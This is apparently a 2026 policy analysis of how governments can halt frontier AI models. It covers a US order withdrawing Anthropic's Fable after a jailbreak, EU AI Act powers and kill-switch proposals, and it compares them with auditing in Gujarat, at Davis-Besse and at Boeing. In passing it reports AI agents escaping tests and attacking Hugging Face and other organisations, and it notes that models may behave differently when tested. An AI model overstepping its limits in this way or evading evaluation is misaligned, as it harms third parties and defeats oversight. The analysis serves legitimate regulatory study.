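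Anthropic later tested the technique and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, even its own older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the ban had taken the best tools away from defenders.

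Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let a set of American organisations use Mythos again, and withdrew it on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. In a letter reported by DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He also wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), which is a different test from alignment in the technical sense.

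The government took Fable, a leading Anthropic model, off the market in an evening. Anthropic opposed the removal, and its revenue did not prevent it. The company's trustees might need months to withdraw a model, and its evaluators cannot do so.

However, the order restricted foreigners' access to the model, not the model itself. If Anthropic could have sorted its customers by nationality, Americans could have kept using a model that Sacks had likened to a weapon. The reported terms did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the model internally or training its successor. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that controls on foreign employees might also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

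### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence, effective immediately. It had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It cited two provisions to justify this one. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian law firm.

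It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Users send Fable questions and get answers, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown found three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, stating that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

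The government could reasonably reply that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code, the version people can read, from the version computers run. Engineers can sometimes do this with a lot of work, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the computer's version as an export of this kind. By the same reasoning, access to a model probably shouldn't count as one just because distillation is possible.

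Rozenshtein suggested that the government could also argue that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a cyber weapon. That argument would fit the law better, but Commerce's letter named the two models and not any kind of answer.

A court might have settled these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Such orders are also harder to challenge because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies, though challengers can still argue that an order went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Anthropic sought relief by sending technical staff to Washington to negotiate with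 the officials who had issued the order.

### Why Anthropic's models and no others

In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The company had insisted on some safeguards for military uses of Claude, and the two were still in court when the June order arrived. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, celebrated the order as proof that the department had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes a suspicion that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked.

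That suspicion may be unfair. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had called better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official who heard from Amazon that the safeguards had a flaw could sensibly have acted first and checked afterwards. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that distrusts this administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

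Nobody outside the government can tell which of these explanations is correct, because Commerce had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to be withdrawn. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, how a company could remove it, and whether other models might be treated the same way.

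Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's test results are right, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A scale like this could give officials a standard for when to intervene, which they would have to apply to every company alike. But for now the companies selling the models are drafting it, and a government that adopted it unchanged would let them decide when its power applies.

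### A voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed a separate executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for early access to the most capable models.

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities.

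2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is able enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.

4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that tended to escape its developer's control, might not count as covered. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei had called on 10 June for mandatory outside testing in both areas, as well as for cyber abilities and automated AI research. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30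 days were too short to find the risks.

The executive order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. But on 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic lost Fable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI added that it didn't believe such a process should become "the long-term default", as RANE (2026) reported. On 8 July, *Axios* reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

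The government had therefore delayed a major product by about twelve days without issuing any order. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his think tank, the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licence but that together they do, because every developer has now seen what may happen to a company that refuses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the political right. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the programme would be voluntary only in name.

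Making requests instead of issuing orders also keeps the government out of court, because a developer that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. It also leaves the public without a written explanation of the decision. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. In October Conner still could not establish which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. He also worries that a president could secretly let one political party use a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that this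 has happened, but if it had, the secrecy might have hidden it. The secrecy also weakens the framework as a safety check, because outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 was approved because it passed a demanding test or because officials had no further objections.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act sets out its powers over general-purpose models, those that can perform many kinds of task. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement.

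| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance | It depends on the developer's answers, though it can fine a developer for false or missing ones |
| Evaluate the model | Test it through an interface or with deeper access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts | It must lack enough information to judge compliance, or be investigating a systemic risk |
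| Require measures | Tell the developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk | To order risk reduction, it needs "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Limit or end the model's availability | It controls only the EU market |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It must hear the developer first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine |

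The Commission can also talk to the developer before requiring anything, and can make the developer's promises binding. These talks give companies the hearing that Anthropic did not get from Commerce, but they take time. For OpenAI, the maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be more than $300 million based on 2025 revenue, compared with at most $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

The first cases concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a similar escape in which Claude attacked three organisations during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or slip to January.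 A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

If the investigations open in December, they will start about five months after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, in September, before the Commission had sent its questions. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, on evidence that many experts considered weak. The Commission will have much better evidence by the time it acts, but the companies may already have replaced the models it is judging.

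### The research exemption

The Commission may not have authority over the incidents. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests, and lawyers were disputing the Act's reach by mid-October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text offers some support for this reading. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell other models in the EU, so they already have duties under the Act.

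The Act also withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, but the attack fits that definition poorly because nobody at OpenAI intended it.

Legislators had a good reason to exempt models that are not yet for sale. Developers need to find a model's faults, and they will test less if each bad result can bring a fine. Still, it would be strange if a law about systemic risk did not cover the worst AI accident of the year because it involved an unreleased model. A sensible reading would protect tests that stay inside their isolated environment and apply the Act once an agent gets out and harms someone else. It is uncertain whether the Court of Justice would accept that reading.

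Even on a generous reading, the Act doesn't give the Commission full power to stop training. The Commission could perhaps require a developer to reduce a risk that arises while it is building a model. But the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its availability on the European market, and no provision clearly allows the Commission to halt a training run in California. There is a similar gap in its power over internal deployment. According to the Act's preamble, the rules for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model only to help build its successor could argue that it fits this description.

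If the Commission demanded costly changes to a model, the developer could also stop offering it in Europe and continue elsewhere. It would lose a large market, which is a strong incentive to comply, but the model would still exist.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block training

Days before Commerce's letter arrived, Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. He also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In his November essay, he proposed that the government should be able to block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases, under a well-defined administrative process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

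This power would close a gap in both the American export order and the European AI Act, which let a company avoid the government by keeping a dangerous model to itself and using it to build a better one. It would also apply to rivals, so a developer that stopped would have less reason to fear losing its customers.

According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project agrees that the government should have the power to stop a model, but doubts that any process can eliminate contested judgement calls given the state of the science. The group expects "many huge problems" but still thinks this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest.

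It argues that a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research would be better than relying on such judgements. Amodei would block models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards, so officials would have to decide how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. To enforce a cap, they would mainly have to know how many chips a company is using and for what. That is hard to find out, but a company trying to protect a favoured model would have less room to dispute it. But a cap would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research.

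The group also disagrees with Amodei about how much one government can achieve. It thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. On that view, a national power to block models would need the backing of an international agreement. Without one, each use of the power would become harder to defend as China caught up.

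Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees. Keeping state law and lawsuits as separate checks makes common-cause failure less likely, because a state attorney general, a jury and a federal agency are unlikely to give way for the same reason at the same time.

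Members of Congress have introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. In August, Representative Ted Lieu argued for a kill switch in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), writing that a person who did what OpenAI's agents had done would have committed a felony. Conner wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has only blunt tools and no standard way to evaluate a security risk. If officials could order a company to switch off one feature or limit one group of customers, they might act earlier, because a mistake would do less harm.

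Court review and disclosure do have drawbacks. If a company could suspend a blocking order by appealing, it would keep a dangerous model running during the weeks when stopping it mattered most. A better arrangement would let an order take effect at once and expire after, say, 30 days unless the agency had published its reasons and persuaded a judge. Commerce's 18-day order would have fitted within that limit, but the department would have known from the start that it might have to defend its evidence in public.

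### What governments want from the models they might stop

The US government doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits, but it wants many of the things that produce them. Trump's June order credits light regulation for America's lead and includes "global AI dominance" among the administration's aims. He was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the draft. The signed version was scaled back, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Competition with China had weakened the review process before it started, much as competition with other companies weakens voluntary pledges.

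The government is also a customer. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA's position is especially awkward because its director decides which models are covered, and its work includes breaking into foreign computer systems. A model that finds unknown software flaws is both a danger and a very useful tool for the agency. The NSA may be happy to keep that model from the public but have little desire for the developer to stop building better ones.

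The ban on Fable is some evidence against this worry, since the administration shut down a leading American model despite the race with China. But the pressure to lift the ban was strong from the start. Rozenshtein expected a quick settlement, partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The security experts who wrote to the government warned that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind, and CEPA, a think tank, later wrote that Chinese competitors had gained ground. No American order can recall those models, since even their developers no longer control them, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). These objections would be much stronger if a ban lasted six months than they were after 18 days.

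The Commission may find it easier than Washington to fine the two companies it is investigating, because both are American and it has less of a stake in them. A recall would be harder, because European businesses and public services use these models too. When Fable disappeared, the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals in his country had been piloting it, and the French politician Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The Commission would cause similar disruption if it withdrew a popular model. Users' protests helped keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for an extra six months, and a regulator would also face complaints from hospitals and employers.

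Both governments also depend on companies for information. The United States learned of Fable's jailbreak from Amazon, and the Commission began by sending OpenAI and Anthropic a list of questions. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so even an honest answer during that time would have been wrong. Government evaluators with their own access to models and records could reduce this dependence. The Commission can demand such access when it evaluates a model, while the American framework relies on developers to offer it.

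A government's power to stop a model is likely to be most independent of commercial pressure when the government has no use for the model. Officials have little reason to protect a chatbot that flatters its users, and they may be too eager to punish a company they are quarrelling with. They have much more reason to be lenient with a model that could give their own country a military advantage, and regulators in older industries have yielded to pressure with less at stake. Moving the decision from the NSA to an agency that neither buys these models nor has the job of keeping America ahead would remove part of this conflict of interest. It would not help if a president who cared mainly about keeping America ahead could overrule the agency or dismiss its head.

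## Auditors and regulators under commercial pressure in older industries

Outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies for only a few months, and the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 lasted 18 days. That record is too short to show how well such checks work when stopping is expensive. Pollution control, nuclear power and aviation have much longer records. In India, economists ran a randomised trial to test what happens when factories choose and pay their own auditors. A regulator drafted an order to shut down the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, then decided not to issue it. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do part of the safety checking on the 737 MAX before two crashes that killed 346 people.

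### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor would visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

The court added some protections against collusion. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and recertification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules had achieved very little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at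 the time), but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers hired engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit.

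### New rules for half the plants

The trial covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned half of the plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.

2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

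3. Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.

4. In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

| Measure, late in the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
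| Particle readings that engineers found in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | About 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, which suggests that some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them and where their work was checked. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme. This matters for AI because many AI governance devices, including Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, depend on picking people of good character.

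About six months after the last audits, an independent survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and her co-authors had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

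The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to respond severely to extreme pollution. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. When pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were that severe. Truthful reports seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the plants expected the regulator to act on them. An AI evaluator can report just as truthfully, but no official is ready to cut off the company's electricity in response.

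### Which parts of the reform mattered

The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The parts also supported one another. Without back-checks, a plant could have bribed the auditor it was assigned. Auditors subject only to back-checks would still have wanted a reputation for leniency, because plants would have decided whom to hire the next year.

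The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it started a year after the rest. When it began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, although actual pollution at their plants was probably falling. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change that year might explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks had an effect by themselves, because auditors who had recently had one became more accurate even at plants under the old rules.

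AI companies have adopted parts of the Gujarat audit reforms. METR worked at Anthropic without pay, which addresses the problem of auditors being paid by the company they audit, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator and no second team repeated the measurements. The Gujarat trial tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much any one of them helps. Under the White House Accord, the six companies are to hire their own auditors, which looks more like Gujarat's old rules than its new ones. This arrangement is also normal elsewhere. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

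The reform was cheap, at an estimated $1,300 per plant, but in each year about three in ten plants filed no audit, and the worst polluters had the most to gain from not filing. The reform was also tested for only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### A shutdown order that the regulator never issued

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not have Gujarat's problem with appointments, because it employs its own experts. It can order a plant to shut down if it lacks reasonable assurance that the plant is safe, and in 2001 it nearly did so at Davis-Besse.

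The danger was in the reactor's vessel head, a steel lid six inches thick. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes passed through the lid to guide the rods that control the reactor's power. In early 2001, the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the circumference of some of their own reactor's tubes. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the reactor could eject the tube and let cooling water escape, and the fuel might then melt.

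In August the NRC asked the plants at highest risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December, which meant shutting down, or to explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November ten of these twelve plants had inspected their tubes or agreed to do so by the deadline, and an eleventh had obtained a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which owned the twelfth, Davis-Besse, still wanted to wait until a refuelling stop due on 30 March 2002. All six other reactors of the same make had turned out to have cracks.

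FirstEnergy told officials that an extra shutdown so soon before refuelling would be expensive. It also said that specialised inspection equipment was scarce, inspectors would receive more radiation than during a normal shutdown, and northwestern Ohio might run short of electricity in winter. Some of these were reasonable concerns for the public as well as the company.

NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant by the end of the year. The NRC Inspector General's *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002) reconstructs what happened next.

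| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | The director of reactor regulation sends the draft order up the chain, writing that it is "unacceptable" to run the plant past December without an inspection |
| 21 November | The draft reaches the commissioners |
| About 27 November | A senior manager tells FirstEnergy's president about the order and asks what the company could do to persuade the NRC not to issue it |
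| 28 November | FirstEnergy offers to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and take other precautions; the staff meet and vote twice |
| 29 November | The director accepts the offer |

In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three staff members favoured the order. In the second vote, everyone agreed that a tube ejection or some other serious event was unlikely before 16 February. The director then spoke to the three dissenters, who did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection.

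Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Five tubes had cracks, fewer and smaller than the NRC had feared. During repairs, workers found that leaking boric acid from the cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the coolant, and it had begun to bulge. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at a commercial American reactor since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The plant stayed closed for two years.

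### The argument over the owner's finances

The NRC Inspector General concluded that the NRC let the plant keep running in large part because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. One of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners, and the director said it was appropriate to consider an owner's costs as long as safety was maintained. Commercial pressure could therefore influence the decision legitimately, without anyone taking a bribe or hoping for a job in the industry.

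The Inspector General also found that officials had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before acting, although the law required only a lack of reasonable assurance. They worried about losing in court, and one senior official said the agency was reluctant to act when a case was "gray". Yet the NRC's lawyers had raised no objection to the order. FirstEnergy's president told investigators that he would have shut the plant by the end of December if the staff had remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would have been enough.

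NRC chairman Meserve replied for all the commissioners within ten days. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), he called the finding about money incorrect. He wrote that the NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and that its experts had agreed unanimously that the plant could run until February. By his account, the August request had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. He also said that the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about the cracks, and that nobody at the time had known about the corrosion. He accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's precautions.

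Meserve was right that the hole in the lid doesn't by itself prove the decision wrong. The corrosion had probably taken several years, so the extra seven weeks did not cause it, and the staff were assessing a different danger. But he relied on the second vote and did not mention the three people who first voted for the order. Someone could think an accident before mid-February was unlikely and still lack the reasonable assurance that the draft order said was missing. By asking the second question, managers made it easier to agree to keep the plant running.

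GAO could not settle the dispute over motive because it found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute either side. The NRC had kept no record of who attended the decisive meeting or how they voted, and sent FirstEnergy its reasons only a year later. Critics of OpenAI have asked its directors to write down their reasons for important safety decisions. Davis-Besse shows that without such a record, even investigators with access to the files may be unable to tell whether money influenced a decision.

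GAO was also sceptical of the risk calculation. The NRC put the chance of a tube failing and letting coolant escape at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance of this then damaging the reactor core at about 1 in 370, for a combined risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. GAO's advisers thought this estimate too low, yet it already exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. One NRC official called FirstEnergy's precautions "window dressing". NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft report lacked balance.

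The NRC had also created what GAO called a "Catch-22". It wanted proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown, but inspectors could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed. OpenAI avoided this problem in August 2026, when it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability. A government with the power to stop a model would need a similar rule about who has to prove what.

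Poor information made these problems worse. The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. Its on-site inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but they did not understand what this meant and did not fully report it. A bolder regulator might have shut the plant down in December, but it would have been looking for cracks rather than corrosion from the acid.

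### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it delegates part of the work to the manufacturer. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, selected Boeing employees check on the FAA's behalf that systems and designs meet the agency's requirements. These employees know the aircraft well and need little briefing, but they work for the company that wants the certificate.

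Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed.

The House of Representatives' transport committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the final report, which the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) introduces. The report blamed poor technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors.

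The second of these refers to the employees with two roles. According to passages quoted by AirInsight, the committee documented several cases in which they failed to give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer. In some cases an employee had raised a concern inside Boeing. CBS News reported that the committee was also worried about Boeing putting undue pressure on these employees.

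Boeing had a clear financial reason to keep quiet about MCAS. If the FAA had treated MCAS as a new function, the agency might have required pilots to train in simulators, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said Boeing staff had agreed at an internal meeting in 2013 never to talk about MCAS outside the company.

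The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Those experts were meant to be a separate check from the Boeing employees who act for the FAA. If Boeing can put pressure on the employees and also persuade the experts' managers, both checks can fail for the same reason.

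According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the FAA replied that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs" but that it welcomed the scrutiny. There is a good case for delegation, because outsiders would take longer to learn a complicated aircraft and might miss faults that its engineers would notice. AI companies can make the same argument for relying on their own safety staff, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee largely does.

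The conflict extended beyond the MAX. In a later report based on whistleblowers' accounts, the Senate Commerce Committee described a man who had to test General Electric's engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". The committee added that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure under the delegation programme.

### A cap on production

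In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four key bolts were missing. The FAA then limited Boeing's MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, a cap that Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025) called unprecedented.

The cap had some advantages over a complete stop. Boeing could keep building and selling aircraft, so the FAA did not have to choose between doing nothing and closing the factory. Officials could also check compliance by counting aircraft. To build more, Boeing had to satisfy the FAA that it could do so safely, whereas at Davis-Besse the NRC had ended up looking for proof of danger.

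For more than a year the cap had little effect. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* explains that output in 2024 was well below 38 a month because of investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the cap only in the second quarter of 2025. In September the FAA let Boeing resume some final safety inspections of new MAX aircraft, more than six years after the crashes, while seeking $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations.

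On 17 October 2025 the FAA raised Boeing's 737 Max production limit to 42 a month. Its inspectors had first extensively reviewed the production lines, according to Yamat and Funk (2025). The agency said it would not change how it oversaw production, and its inspectors kept working at Boeing's plants through that autumn's government shutdown (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, 2025).

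The cap therefore restricted Boeing for a few months at most. The FAA raised the limit only after inspecting the factories, but we don't know whether it would have refused for a year or two while Boeing had the workers, parts and orders to build faster. The increase also helped Boeing's finances, though nothing in the FAA's stated reasons suggests that this influenced its decision.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

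These industries had fairly settled standards. Gujarat allowed 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of chimney gas, Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, and everyone agreed that the panel needed its bolts. AI has few standards this clear. OpenAI had no written standard for a Critical model's safeguards when it released Astra. An evaluator who is right to object to a release may have no number to cite, which makes the objection easier to dismiss.

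The older technologies also changed more slowly. The NRC had known for over two decades that the metal in these tubes could crack. Four months passed between its request for inspections and a decision, and the reactor did not change in that time. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about it. A regulator that worked at the NRC's pace would often be studying a model that its developer had already replaced.

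The harm from AI is also harder to measure. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked because a second engineer could take nearly the same reading a few days later. Repeating a test should be easier in one way with AI, since a second team can test an identical copy of the model. But the tests may be poor, or the model may behave differently during testing, so two teams could agree and both be wrong. Nobody can pay evaluators for accurately estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

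Random assignment would be difficult too. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms available in its first year, but very few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Each new evaluator would need access to valuable secrets, and would probably need more than a year to learn how a company works. Duflo and her co-authors suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing. A production cap like Boeing's would not carry over directly to AI either. Building fewer aircraft leaves fewer chances for a missing bolt, but a single AI model can do a great deal of harm, so a limit would have to apply to something else, such as computing power.

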